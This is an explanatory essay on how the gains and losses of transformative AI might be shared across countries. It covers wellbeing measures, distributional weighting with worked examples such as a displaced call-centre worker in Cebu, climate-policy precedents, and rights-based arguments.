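# Sharing the gains and losses of transformative AI across countries and cultures: global wellbeing as a policy target

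## What AI's gains and losses are, and what wellbeing means

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy and society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined the term roughly this way in 2016. This definition let people discuss the consequences of AI without first settling whether a machine thinks or matches a human at every task. A change on that scale would reach most of the world's more than eight billion people and would probably make some much richer and others poorer, at least for a time. Economists, philosophers and governments disagree about how policymakers should weigh those people's gains and losses against each other, and about what counts as a gain.

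The bar for calling a technology transformative is high. Economists use the phrase "general-purpose technology" for inventions such as the steam engine and the semiconductor, which spread through many industries, keep improving and prompt further inventions. In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, the philosophers Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) call a technology transformational if it profoundly affects many aspects of life. They expect advanced AI to qualify but accept that it might not. The comparison with the Industrial Revolution is also a warning about distribution. Industrialisation opened an income gap between western Europe and most of the rest of the world, which historians call the Great Divergence. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) alluded to that history in the title of its report on AI and inequality between countries, *The Next Great Divergence*.

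### Where AI stands in late 2026

AI systems now carry out complex tasks on their own, where a few years ago they mostly made predictions or produced text and images. OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, reported 1.2 billion active users in the second half of 2026, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* (2026). Microsoft, counting use across all AI products, estimated that 18.8% of the world's working-age people used AI in the second quarter of 2026, with 28.8% in the richer countries of the Global North and 16.2% in the Global South, according to a Chinese news item, IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). The gap had widened.

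The gap between the extremes is wider than the gap between those averages. In some high-income economies, two in three people use AI tools, compared with about one in twenty in many low-income countries, according to UNDP's *The Next Great Divergence*. UNDP also reports that nearly 70% of AI users live in developing countries, which is consistent with lower rates of use there. Microsoft's three percentages imply that about four-fifths of working-age people live in the Global South, so even a much lower rate of use there yields about two-thirds of all users.

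Far fewer countries supply AI than use it. According to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026), a small number of companies in a few economies control the most advanced models and the chips and data centres that run them. Most of the leading companies are American, and China comes second. The World Bank judges that building a frontier model is not a realistic near-term goal for most developing countries.

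### What people stand to gain and lose

Cheaper goods and services are the most general gain. If software does work that used to need a lawyer, a radiologist or a programmer, competition should lower its price, and buyers benefit even if they never use the software themselves. The effect could be largest where experts are scarce. The World Bank points to faster medical screening, better weather forecasts for farmers and help for teachers planning lessons. UNDP cites flood forecasts in northeast India that are twice as accurate as before, AI tutors on trial in Bhutan's schools, and a credit-scoring system in Mongolia that has brought more than $70 million in small loans to nearly 4,000 businesses.

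These cases are real, but they are modest evidence about transformative AI. The World Bank notes that most of the visible gains in public services come from predictive algorithms, an older and narrower technology than the systems that now act on their own. Several of the figures also count the people reached. For example, UNDP counts about 39 million Vietnamese farmers who receive data through digital tools, but this count doesn't show whether their harvests or incomes rose.

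Profit is a different kind of gain because it goes first to owners: founders, employees with shares, investors and pension funds. Some of it goes to governments as tax, mainly in the countries where the companies book their earnings.

The losses from AI can include jobs and wages. UNDP reports that women's employment is nearly twice as exposed to AI as men's. "Exposed" here means that AI could do or change much of the work, which may lead to a lost job, a lower wage or a more productive worker. Workers who keep their jobs can still lose bargaining power, since an employer who could replace them with software has less reason to grant a raise. Countries can lose bargaining power too, because a government that attracts foreign companies with inexpensive labour has less to offer them once machines are cheaper.

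AI can cause losses beyond lost pay, and national accounts would not record them as costs. A skilled translator whose neighbours no longer need her loses standing as well as income. People who speak a small language may gradually stop using it because the clinic, the bank and the school all work better in English. UNDP observes that rural and minority groups are often missing from AI training data, and the World Bank warns that a tool trained in rich countries may give advice that conflicts with local norms.

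Gains and losses may fall on different people, and in different countries, for reasons that have little to do with anyone's intentions. When an insurer in Ohio replaces a call centre in the Philippines with software, the saving appears in one country and the unemployment in the other, and the government that could tax the saving owes nothing to the people who lost their work. Using AI well also takes reliable electricity, good schools, working institutions and data in local languages, all of which poorer countries tend to lack. (How far the gains reach poorer countries anyway is a matter of dispute among forecasters.)

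Protection against loss is just as uneven. In 2023 only 16.7% of the world's unemployed people had unemployment protection, and 3.8 billion people had no social protection, according to the UN Statistics Division's *No poverty*. According to UNDP, an estimated 88% of jobs in India are informal, which usually means no contract, no severance pay and no record showing a government whom to compensate.

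### The starting point

AI arrives in a world that is already very unequal. The World Bank's *Poverty* overview (2026) defines extreme poverty as living on less than $3 per person per day, at 2021 prices and adjusted for what money buys in each country. It reports that about 2.3 billion people lived below that line in 1990 and 824 million, or one person in ten, in 2024, the latest year with enough household surveys. The projection for 2026, based on forecasts of economic growth, is 811 million. Growth in East and South Asia did most to reduce the total, and 71% of people still in extreme poverty live in sub-Saharan Africa, where progress has been much slower.

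The consumption gap between people in extreme poverty and the average person has grown. According to the World Bank's *The extreme poor are being left behind in a growing world*, the average person in the world consumed about $13 worth of goods and services a day in 1990 and $22 in 2026, while the average for people in extreme poverty rose from $1.80 to $1.95, leaving a gap of about $20 a day. Part of the difference in growth follows from the definition of extreme poverty, since anyone whose consumption passes $3 a day is no longer counted in the group.

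The differences between countries are larger still. Price-adjusted output per person is more than twenty times as high in high-income countries as in low-income ones. The economist Branko Milanovic estimated in 2015 that a person's country, together with how income is distributed within it, accounts for more than half of the variation in incomes worldwide. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh treat birthplace as a moral matter as well as a statistical one because nobody chooses where they are born.

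Internet access follows the same pattern. ITU (2026), the UN agency for digital technologies, estimates that 2 billion people are offline, with 93% of people online in high-income countries and 32% in low-income ones. Lack of coverage explains little of this, because 97% of the world's population lives within reach of at least a 3G signal. Cost matters more, as the median price of a basic mobile data plan is 1.2% of average income worldwide and 6.1% in the least developed countries. Only 57% of people aged ten and over in low-income countries own a mobile phone. The World Bank therefore places some hope in "small AI", its term for tools that work through text messages and voice calls on simple phones.

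### Three accounts of wellbeing

All these figures concern money and equipment, which matter because of what they do for people's lives. Wellbeing is how well a person's life goes for that person. Philosophers usually divide accounts of wellbeing into three kinds, a division that Derek Parfit made standard in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Researchers collect evidence differently for each kind.

On the first account, a life goes well to the extent that it feels good. Pleasure, calm and enjoyment make it better, while pain, fear and boredom make it worse. Researchers measure this by asking about recent experience. The polling company Gallup, for example, asks people in more than 140 countries whether they felt enjoyment, worry, sadness or stress during much of the previous day. The account is appealing because suffering seems bad whatever anyone believes about it. The best-known objection is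 Robert Nozick's 1974 thought experiment, in which a person floats in a tank while a machine supplies any experience they like. Many people say they would refuse to plug in, and if they have good reason to refuse, something besides feelings matters to them.

A second family of accounts holds that a life goes well when the person gets what they want, whether or not it brings them pleasure. Most of economics rests on this idea, and economists use income as a stand-in for welfare because more money lets people get more of what they would choose. The survey question that fits this idea best is the ladder, which the psychologist Hadley Cantril devised in the 1960s. Respondents picture a ladder with steps numbered from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best, and say which step they are on now. Their answer is a life evaluation, a person's own rating of their life as a whole. In recent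 years national averages have ranged from above 7 in the Nordic countries to below 2 in Afghanistan.

Life-satisfaction scores are only a loose measure of whether people have got what they want. People can be wrong about this, like a husband who never finds out he was betrayed, and some philosophers treat satisfaction with one's life as a separate account of wellbeing. A score of 6 may also not mean the same thing to everyone. A deeper objection to relying on preferences is that people who have never had much may learn to want little, so a policymaker who gives them only what they ask for would leave them where they are.

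That objection leads many people to the third family, which holds that certain things make a life better whether or not the person enjoys or wants them. Health, knowledge, friendship and freedom appear on most such lists. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum developed a version based on capabilities, meaning what a person is able to do and be. On this version, someone who is fasting is in a different position from someone who is starving, because the person fasting could eat. The natural measure is an index of several goods. UNDP and the University of Oxford publish one that covers ten kinds of deprivation across health, education and living standards. It counts people as poor if their household's deprivations add up to at least a third of the total weight. The obvious difficulty is deciding who writes the list and sets the weights.

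Whether global poverty appears to be rising or falling depends partly on how it is measured. In September 2026 the World Bank projected a slight fall in extreme poverty, from 10.1% of the world's people in 2024 to 9.8% in 2026. Three weeks later UNDP announced that its poverty index had risen for the first time since its creation in 2010, with 1.2 billion people in acute poverty (The Straits Times, *Global poverty index rises for first time since its 2010 creation*, 2026). Population growth explains part of that rise, and the two organisations use different surveys and years. They also measure different things. A household can rise above the World Bank's line of $3 a day and still lack clean water, which UNDP's index counts as a deprivation.

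### One person, three answers

Suppose Lorna, a 41-year-old in Cebu, in the Philippines, answers calls at night for an American insurer and earns $6,000 a year. The insurer then hands the calls to an AI system, and Lorna takes her children back to her mother's village, where she runs a small shop and earns $3,000 a year.

Her days improve. She sleeps at night, eats with her children and no longer spends ten hours with angry strangers. She would tell Gallup that she feels more enjoyment and less stress than a year earlier. But she had wanted to put her eldest daughter through nursing school and buy the flat they were renting, and she has given up on both, so her rating on the ladder has fallen from 7 to 5.

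UNDP's index would show almost nothing. The family now cooks on a wood fire and has no safe drinking water nearby, and each of these deprivations has a weight of one eighteenth. Together they add up to one ninth, well short of the one third at which a household counts as poor. If one of the children also dropped out of school, the total would rise by one sixth to five eighteenths, still just under the threshold. Nussbaum's longer list of capabilities would cover more of the changes (better health and closer family ties, less control over her working life), but it has no weights, so they can't be added into a total.

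The answers "better", "worse" and "about the same" could all be accurate, and a larger sample or a better questionnaire would not reconcile them. The accounts of wellbeing agree about a great deal, including that a child who dies of malaria and a family that goes hungry are losing something. They disagree mainly once basic needs are met, as they are for many of the people whose jobs AI may change.

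### Three decisions for a policymaker

The first is whose wellbeing counts, and how much. If the insurer passes its savings on and 1,000 American customers each pay $6 less a year, they gain $6,000 in total, while Lorna loses $3,000. If each government counts only its own citizens, the US government sees a gain of $6,000 and the Philippine government sees a loss of $3,000. Someone who adds up everyone's dollars finds the world $3,000 better off, but someone who thinks a dollar matters more than twice as much to Lorna as to the customers finds it worse off.

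Wellbeing can be measured in dollars, by points on a life-evaluation ladder, by yesterday's mood or by a count of deprivations. The choice of measure would change who receives money and whether the preferred remedy for Lorna is cash, a new job or a water pump for the village.

The last decision is who represents the people affected. Lorna can vote in the Philippines, but not in the country where the insurer chose the software, where the company that built it pays most of its tax, and where legislators would decide whether any of that tax should go abroad.

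## The case for giving everyone's wellbeing equal weight

One view, which philosophers call the impartial view, is that everyone's wellbeing counts equally. If Lorna in Cebu becomes a little better off, the world improves as much as it would if one of the insurer's American customers became better off by the same amount. The best-known defenders of this view are utilitarians, who hold that the best policy is the one that leads to the most total wellbeing.

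Supporters usually start from cases in which location seems irrelevant. A toothache hurts as much in Manila as in Cleveland, and nobody earns their place of birth. The economist John Harsanyi made a more formal argument in the 1950s. Suppose someone must choose between two policies without knowing which of the affected people they will be, with an equal chance of being each one. Harsanyi argued that a rational chooser would pick the policy with the higher average wellbeing, which gives everyone's wellbeing equal weight. The political philosopher John Rawls replied in 1971 that a chooser with so much at stake would be more cautious and want to protect whoever ends up worst off.

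A government that gives everyone's wellbeing equal weight can still direct most of its effort to its own citizens, if it knows their needs better and can reach them more cheaply. People who think a government should favor its citizens for more than these practical reasons reject equal weighting. Equal weighting is compatible with any of the accounts of wellbeing, but it requires comparing one person's wellbeing with another's, which many economists think is impossible. In practice, economists mostly work with income or consumption, because those figures exist for almost every country.

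### Why dollars count unequally when people count equally

An extra $100 might pay a year's school fees for a family on $1,000 a year, while a family on $60,000 might not notice it. If the two families' wellbeing matters equally, the $100 does more good in the poorer one. Economists make this exact with a social welfare function, a rule that combines the wellbeing of many people into one ranking of outcomes. The utilitarian function adds up each person's utility, the economist's number for wellbeing, and the usual formula for utility at consumption c is:

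u(c) = c^(1−η) / (1−η), or log c when η = 1

The elasticity of marginal utility, η (eta), measures how fast an extra dollar loses value as a person gets richer. When income rises by 1%, the next dollar becomes worth about η% less. In the formula, η is the same at every income.

The value of one more dollar is the slope of this function, c^(−η). Dividing the slope at a person's own income by the slope at some reference income gives that person's distributional weight, the number that says how much a dollar to them counts against a dollar to someone on the reference income:

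w = (reference income / own income)^η

When η = 1, a dollar to someone with an income of $1,000 counts 60 times as much as a dollar to someone with an income of $60,000. It counts about 205 times as much when η = 1.3 and 3,600 times as much when η = 2. When η = 0, every dollar counts the same.

Economists estimate η from how much people pay to avoid risk, how they spread spending over their lives, and how reported satisfaction varies with income. Prest, Rennels and colleagues (2024) give 1 to 2 as the typical range, and the UK Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* lists estimates of 1.3 and 1.5. Raising a 60-fold income gap to the power η turns small differences in η into large differences in the weight, so the evidence supports a large weight much better than it supports any particular one. How much a person would pay to avoid a gamble with their own income is also evidence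 about that person's life, and using it to compare two different people requires a further assumption.

### One policy worked through

Suppose a decision about AI affects two groups of equal size. Each person in the first group earns $60,000 a year and gains $3,000. Each person in the second earns $1,000 and loses $60, perhaps because software has taken over some of the work they used to sell abroad.

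The policy raises total income by $2,940 for every pair of people, one from each group, but at η = 1 it lowers their total utility. Utility is then the logarithm of income, so equal percentage changes count equally. The richer person's 5% gain adds 0.049 to utility, while the poorer person's 6% loss subtracts 0.062. At η = 1.3, the loss in utility is more than four times the gain. The policy raises total utility only if η is below about 0.94.

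The policy would still pass a conventional cost-benefit analysis, because the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. Compensation would take $60 of each winner's $3,000 gain, or 2%. If the winners actually pay, the poorer group is no worse off, the richer group keeps $2,940 each, and the sum of logs rises by 0.048. So someone who gives everyone equal weight would object to adopting the policy without the payment, but not to the technology or the growth it brings. Prest and colleagues note that such compensation is rare in practice. It is even harder across a border, where no single tax office covers both groups.

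The same method applies to Lorna's insurer. If each of its 1,000 customers earns $60,000 and saves $6 a year, their gains in log income add up to 0.1. Lorna's income falls from $6,000 to $3,000, a loss of 0.69, which is almost seven times as much. Multiplying her lost dollars by her weight would understate this loss. At $6,000, a dollar counts 10 times as much for her as for a customer, so her loss would come out at only five times the customers' gain. The weight is exact only for small changes, because each further dollar she loses lowers her wellbeing more than the one before.

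### Extra priority for the worse off

The utilitarian function favours poorer people only because money adds more to their wellbeing. A utilitarian would be indifferent between giving one unit of wellbeing to a rich person and giving it to a poor person. A prioritarian would prefer to give it to the poor person, because prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, even after allowing for how much it improves that person's life.

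Adler, Anthoff and colleagues (2017) apply both functions in a climate model in *Priority for the worse-off and the social cost of carbon*. Their prioritarian version first measures each person's utility from a baseline close to bare subsistence, set at $500 of consumption a year. It then applies a second function, g, whose curve flattens as wellbeing rises. The parameter γ (gamma) sets how quickly the curve flattens. Setting γ = 0 gives the utilitarian function, and larger values give more priority to the worse off. The table applies both functions to the example above, using the paper's central values of η = 1, γ = 1 and a baseline of $500.

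| | Utilitarian | Prioritarian |
|---|---|---|
| What it adds up | u(c) | g(u(c) − u(baseline)) |
| One unit of wellbeing moves from a better-off to a worse-off person | No change | Improvement |
| Weight of a dollar at $1,000, against one at $60,000 | 60 | About 414 |
| Gain to the richer person in the example | 0.049 | 0.010 |
| Loss to the poorer person in the example | 0.062 | 0.094 |

The two functions use different units, so only ratios within a column are meaningful. The loss is about 1.3 times the gain under the utilitarian function and about nine times the gain under the prioritarian one.

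Amartya Sen gave a clear reason to do more than maximize total wellbeing. Someone with a severe disability may get less wellbeing from each dollar than a healthy person, so a utilitarian dividing a fixed budget could give the disabled person less, even though they started out worse off. Giving extra weight to the wellbeing of people who are worse off counteracts this.

The prioritarian function's baseline is also a weak point. Adler and colleagues say openly that choosing it is an ethical judgement, and the choice greatly affects the weight given to the very poor. Lowering the baseline from $500 to $100 cuts the weight in the table from 414 to about 170, while raising it to $900 increases the weight to about 2,400. The philosophers Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve raise a different objection. In their example, a doctor has one patient, who faces an equal chance of a mild or a severe illness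 and can be given only one of two treatments in advance. If the treatments offer the same expected benefit, the patient has no reason to prefer either. A prioritarian would still favour the treatment for the severe illness, although nobody else's interests are involved.

### Weights that cancel inequality

Many climate economists weight people's utility so that an extra dollar counts the same whether it goes to a rich person or a poor one. These Negishi weights, named after the economist Takashi Negishi, rise with income in exact proportion to the fall in the benefit of an extra dollar. When η = 1, an extra dollar does 60 times as much for someone on $1,000 as for someone on $60,000, but the richer person's utility gets 60 times the weight, so the two factors cancel. Adding up dollars across countries, as a forecast of AI's effect on world output does, has nearly the same effect for small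 changes.

*Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World* (Lang, 2025) attributes this choice mostly to technical reasons. In 1960 Negishi proved that maximising a suitably weighted sum of utilities finds the outcome that competitive markets would reach, which makes the weights a convenient way to simulate a market. William Nordhaus and Zili Yang, who built the climate model RICE in the 1990s, wanted to keep it from recommending huge transfers from rich regions to poor ones, which they thought politically unrealistic. They also wanted a single worldwide carbon price, so that emissions would fall at the lowest monetary cost.

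Elizabeth Stanton and colleagues objected on ethical grounds in 2009 that such models treat human welfare as more valuable in the richer parts of the world. Stanton also found the models inconsistent, because they count a dollar as worth less to future people, who are assumed to be richer, but do not make the same adjustment between rich and poor people alive today. Other economists showed that the version in RICE, which adjusts the weights in every period, distorts how much each region saves.

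Nordhaus defended the weights by saying they were not a moral judgement. If the existing distribution of wealth is unacceptable, he wrote, the maximisation is "purely algorithmic and has no compelling normative properties". That defence is fair for a model that only predicts what markets will do, but it fails when somebody presents the resulting carbon price as the one the world ought to adopt. A second defence is to choose the efficient policy first and deal with inequality through transfers. This works only if the transfers are made, and Lang replies that the efficient amount of emission cuts itself depends on who has the money, since richer people will pay more to avoid damage.

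Lang then ran RICE with Negishi weights and with equal weights, ruling out transfers between countries. Giving everyone equal weight raised the best single carbon price for 2025 by about 15%. When prices could differ between regions, they rose in rich countries and fell in poor ones, and total emissions over time were 21% lower than with Negishi weights. Africa drives much of the increase in the single price, because in the model it suffers the most damage and has the fastest-growing population. Lang compares Negishi weights to "one dollar, one vote" and equal weights, approximately, to "one person, one vote".

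In Lang's theoretical model, equal weights can also lead to weaker climate policy if cutting emissions harms poor countries more than it helps them. Similarly, whether equal weight favours faster or slower AI development depends on how the gains and losses are distributed.

### What weighting does to the price of carbon

Economists have done the most work on worldwide weighting in climate policy, where its effects are large. The social cost of carbon is the damage, in money, from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency put it at $190. Prest and colleagues recalculated it with weights based on the median American income and η = 1.4, the value US government analysts had recommended. Weighting alone multiplied the estimate by nearly eight. The results ranged from $400 to more than $1,300 a tonne, depending on how heavily the researchers discounted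 the wellbeing of future people.

The increase is so large because most of the damage falls outside the United States, on people poorer than the median American, whose income is above roughly the 90th percentile worldwide. A country with a third of the US income per person gets a weight of nearly five. The estimate also depends heavily on η. Values between 1 and 1.5 multiply the estimate by roughly 4 to 10, and η = 2 multiplies it by more than 25.

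A weighted cost of $1,300 means that a tonne does as much harm as taking $1,300 from someone on the median American income. Taking that sum from a poor farmer would do far more harm. The weighted cost is lower when the reference country is poorer, and Anthoff, Hepburn and Tol, in *Equity weighting and the marginal damage costs of climate change*, found that estimates differ by two orders of magnitude depending on the reference region. This variation doesn't undermine the method because, as Prest and colleagues explain, the reference income works like a unit of measurement and drops out as long as the analyst weights a policy's costs in the same way as its benefits. Comparing weighted damages with unweighted costs is an error because the choice of reference income then affects the result.

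A more serious difficulty is that these models use η to represent dislike of risk, the lower value of money to richer future generations, and concern about inequality between people alive today. There is no reason one number should fit all three. *Inequality and the Social Cost of Carbon* (Anthoff and Emmerling, 2016) separated concern about inequality between regions from concern about inequality over time, and its central estimate rose by a factor of about 2.5 from a US perspective, which is still substantial but well short of eight.

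Forecasts of inequality also matter. The economist van der Ploeg and co-authors estimated the social cost of carbon at $125 when they ignored inequality within each generation, $81 if that inequality falls over time, and $213 if it rises. Anyone weighting the effects of AI would also need to forecast inequality, with less agreement about whether it will rise or fall.

### What governments do

Britain uses distributional weights, within limits. HM Treasury's *The Green Book (2026)* (2026), the manual that British officials must follow when they propose significant public spending, bases the weight on median household income, adjusted for family size:

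weight = (national median income / group's median income)^1.3

A group on half the national median income gets a weight of about 2.5. Officials must show the unweighted result beside the weighted one. The Treasury asks for an estimate of the effects on different groups' welfare only when redistribution is an objective or the distributional effects are highly significant. The manual also allows officials to count effects on life satisfaction directly. The Treasury isn't consistent about η. Its discounting guidance uses 1.0 to compare people now with richer people in the future, while the weights use 1.3 to compare rich and poor people today.

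The manual defines social value as value to UK residents, so the weights also apply only to them. If a British insurer had moved Lorna's work to software, an official following the manual could give extra weight to savings for poor British customers but would count her loss as zero.

The United States went further for a short time. Until 2023 its federal agencies had never used distributional weights in cost-benefit analysis. In November of that year the Office of Management and Budget revised Circular A-4, its instructions for analysing regulations. Agencies could now weight costs and benefits using an η of 1.4, and could in some cases count effects on foreigners living abroad (Febrizio, Hay and Xie, 2025, *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*). Weighting was optional, and agencies still had to publish unweighted figures. The new version began to apply to proposed rules in March 2024.

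It lasted less than a year. On 29 January 2025 the Department of Transportation barred its staff from using estimates of the social cost of carbon and went back to the 2003 circular, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *DOT Halts Use of Social Cost of Carbon, Reverts to 2003 Circular A-4*. President Trump then ordered the 2023 version withdrawn across the whole government. Susan Dudley, a former head of the White House office that reviews regulations, called this "the right thing to do", according to E&E News' *Trump's 10-for-1 regs order jettisons rulemaking revamp*. The budget office reinstated the 2003 text in February. In April its director, Russell Vought, issued a memorandum, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*, that replaced the 2023 edition of a companion circular on federal programmes with the 1992 edition.

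Germany has gone furthest in combining the two ideas. As of 2024, its official social cost of carbon applied weights to damage around the world, with German income as the reference. These cases show that governments choose separately how much a poor person's dollar counts and whether foreigners count at all. Britain accepts the economic reasoning behind the weights but applies it only to its own residents, which falls well short of the impartial view. Some economists think a national government would be right to stop short of that view. Anthoff and Tol (2007), in *On International Equity Weights and National Decision Making on Climate Change*, argue that the usual global weights don't suit a national decision maker because they don't value domestic damage at domestic prices.

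### If the windfall is very large

Giving everyone's wellbeing equal weight would require much less of rich countries if AI made them much richer. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, consider a future in which machines greatly outperform people at almost all intellectual work and the economy grows enormously. They ask how people with very different politics should adjust their views if this happened, without arguing that it is likely.

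Bostrom and colleagues imagine an economy so large that 5% of world output would give every person $40,000 a year, plus excellent healthcare and other services. It would need to be 50 to 75 times the size of the 2017 economy, or about six doublings. Output per person doubled roughly every 35 years over the past century, and at that pace six doublings would take about two centuries. Bostrom and colleagues expect advanced AI to speed up growth greatly, and cite the economist Robin Hanson's view that doublings could eventually come every year or even every month.

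The logarithmic function shows why this would change the argument. Giving up 5% of income lowers a person's wellbeing by 0.051 however rich they are, while going from $1,000 to $40,000 a year raises it by 3.7, over 70 times as much. Giving everyone about $40,000 a year would cost several times what the world produces today, but a twentieth of output in the imagined economy.

A small share of a huge economy could satisfy many other aims too, if money is the only obstacle. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a planner who cares a great deal about providing cheap meat and only slightly about animals. The planner allows factory farms in a poor economy but discourages them in a rich enough one. So the amount of generosity matters less than making sure it isn't zero. A state rich enough to end poverty abroad with 0.1% of its output might do nearly all the good available by giving that much,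 and add much less by going from 1% to 10%. Bostrom and colleagues call this minimal generosity "epsilon-magnanimity", after the mathematical symbol for a very small quantity.

They offer two further reasons for sharing that don't require anyone to care about all people equally. The first is insurance. Nobody yet knows who will build the most advanced systems or where, and most people value a secure share more than a small chance of a fortune, so nearly everyone could benefit from agreeing in advance to split the gains. The second is fairness about risk. If the technology could go catastrophically wrong, a girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of AI bears part of the danger, so she ought to receive part of the benefit if things go well.

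Ending extreme poverty is already cheap, which weakens the argument from cheapness. On the World Bank's figures, raising everyone in extreme poverty exactly to the $3-a-day line would cost about $310 billion a year in price-adjusted dollars, roughly 0.5% of world consumption. The real cost would be higher, since nobody can find every poor household or pay it without overheads. Still, the low cost has not been enough to end extreme poverty, which suggests that much depends on whether people commit to sharing before the gains arrive. Growth also can't satisfy every aim. Two countries that claim the same territory will still disagree when both are rich, and Bostrom and colleagues limit their claim to aims that nobody directly opposes.

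### What equal weight would demand

Critics have long complained that the impartial view is too demanding. In 1972 the philosopher Peter Singer argued that people who can prevent something very bad ought to do so, unless they would have to sacrifice something comparably important. If this principle were applied strictly, someone on $60,000 would have to keep giving to someone on $1,000 until both had $30,500. Lang argues similarly that a utilitarian planner would equalise consumption across countries if transfers had no limits or costs. Every American would then live on the current world average of roughly $8,000 a year. Most people think that morality allows them more freedom than this to pursue their own projects and look after their own families.

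Defenders reply that the view ranks policies and doesn't say how much each person must sacrifice when others fail to do their part. They also reply that critics count the burden on the giver but overlook the burden on the person who goes without, who may lose a child to malaria. Prioritarians can sometimes add that, in the climate model of Adler and colleagues, even modest priority for the worse off prevents extreme sacrifices by people alive today for future generations. But it does so because those generations will mostly be richer, and the same priority raises what rich people owe to poor people now.

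For people who are already rich, I think, the objection keeps much of its force.

It is weaker against sharing a windfall that nobody has received yet. In the worked example, paying full compensation leaves each richer person $2,940 better off than before the policy.

### Lost incentives

Sharing can also reduce the total gains. If governments tax away most of what an AI company earns, investors may build less, and poor countries could lose more from slower progress than they gain from the transfers. Giving a high weight to poor people's gains also seems to justify a lot of waste. The economist Arthur Okun compared redistribution to carrying water in a leaky bucket. If a dollar counts 60 times as much for someone on $1,000 as for someone on $60,000, more than 98% of each dollar transferred from the richer person to the poorer one could leak away without reducing total wellbeing.

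Utilitarians reply that they already take lost output into account. In 1971 James Mirrlees showed how to find the best income tax when high rates discourage work. In his model, the tax that maximises total wellbeing stops well short of equalising incomes because of that effect. And even if a programme that loses much of its money to waste is better than doing nothing, that is no reason to choose it over a cash payment that delivers most of the money.

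It is unclear how much incentives would matter after AI transforms the economy. Bostrom and colleagues note that a generous basic income today could reduce the supply of labour, which would be less of a worry if machines did most of the work. But investors would still need a return, and companies can move profits between countries. Taxing only the profits above what investors need to go ahead would do the least damage, but officials would have to identify those profits, and investors would have to trust them not to tax more.

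### Trade-offs between persons

Rawls's best-known complaint about utilitarianism was that it ignores the separateness of persons. A person may sensibly accept pain at the dentist for the sake of their later health. But when a planner imposes a loss on one person so that others can gain, the person who loses gets nothing in return.

Lorna's case shows how this can happen even with weights that favour the poor. With 1,000 customers saving $6 each, her loss outweighed their gains. With about 7,000 customers, their gains outweigh her loss in the sum of logs, so a utilitarian would accept halving her income to save 7,000 much richer people $6 each. The prioritarian function from the table raises the number to about 15,700. No value of γ prevents this outcome, because enough tiny gains will always add up to more than one large loss.

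Some philosophers avoid this by comparing people one at a time and siding with whoever has the strongest individual complaint. Lorna's $3,000 far outweighs any one customer's $6, so her complaint prevails however many customers there are. But governments build roads, approve medicines and lower tariffs knowing that a few people will lose badly while millions gain a little. Applied strictly, the rule would forbid such trades and rule out much of what makes countries richer. Utilitarians add that someone who loses from one policy usually gains from many others, though this is more plausible within one country than between Cebu and Ohio.

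Compensation would settle this particular case. Seven thousand customers save $42,000 a year between them, and $3,000 of that would restore Lorna's income.

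## The case that AI's gains are owed to everyone

For a utilitarian, whether Lorna should get her $3,000 back depends on whether repaying her would do the most for total wellbeing. Some philosophers hold instead that everyone is entitled to a share of what advanced technology produces, including people who lost nothing to it, and that denying them any share wrongs them no matter how high total wellbeing rises.

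Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue at length that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology. (Gabriel works at Google DeepMind, which would presumably have to pay if the argument succeeds.) A purely theoretical opportunity, such as a free chatbot for someone who has no phone, doesn't count as a material benefit. Their thesis doesn't require equal shares or give people a vote on how companies run the technology. It also leaves open whether the benefit arrives as cash, as a service or through a public health system.

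The argument that AI's gains are owed to everyone starts from two inventions. In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed forceps that could save mothers and babies in difficult births. They hid the design for more than three generations to protect their business. In 1959 Nils Bohlin, an engineer at Volvo, invented the three-point seat belt, and the company let every other carmaker use the patent for free. The belt has since saved an estimated 250,000 to 350,000 lives in the United States alone. The Chamberlens invented the forceps themselves and injured nobody with them, so anyone who thinks they did wrong by hiding the design accepts that inventors can owe something to strangers.

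### Human rights and the idea of enough

Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) gives everyone a right "to share in scientific advancement and its benefits". Latin American delegates championed it because they saw access to science as a condition of economic development. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh rely on a shorter list of rights than international law does, covering only what a minimally decent life requires, such as food, health care, shelter and schooling. If a technology is the only or best feasible way to secure one of these, as with a drug that stops an epidemic, people who lack the technology have a claim strong enough to override its owner's exclusive control.

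Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that most uses of AI don't pass this test yet. They think this could change if AI becomes as pervasive as earlier general-purpose technologies, and if people can have a claim to a technology that is important, but not strictly necessary, for securing a right. They add that what people can claim as a basic right depends partly on what their era can provide. For example, if AI made good medical advice nearly free, going without it would start to look like a violation of a basic right.

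States have the first duty to meet these claims. When a state can't or won't, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think the duty passes to whoever is best able to help, which could be a richer country or an AI company. Several capable parties may then each wait for another to act. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh respond that each should do its fair share and, when others plainly fail to do theirs, take on part of the others' share too.

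Under the rights argument, a person who already lives decently has no further claim, however rich AI makes other people. The sufficiency view has the same cut-off, since it holds that what matters most is that nobody falls below a decent minimum. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1987 that if everyone had enough, it would not matter morally that some had more. Prioritarians, by contrast, give extra weight to helping the worse-off person at every level of income.

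The sufficiency view avoids one problem with utilitarianism, because no number of $6 savings could justify pushing a family below the minimum. But whether a family has a claim then depends on where the minimum is set. Lorna's family probably has no claim if it is the World Bank's $3 a day, but they do if it includes safe drinking water. The view can also rank a small gain that lifts one person above the minimum ahead of a large gain to someone who stays far below it.

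### Doing good, and the luck of birth

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh next argue from beneficence, the duty to do good for others. They rely on the premise that anyone who can do something extraordinarily good with little sacrifice ought to do it. People of many outlooks accept this premise, which is less demanding than the utilitarian version of the duty. The argument has no upper limit and covers any benefit, not only basic needs.

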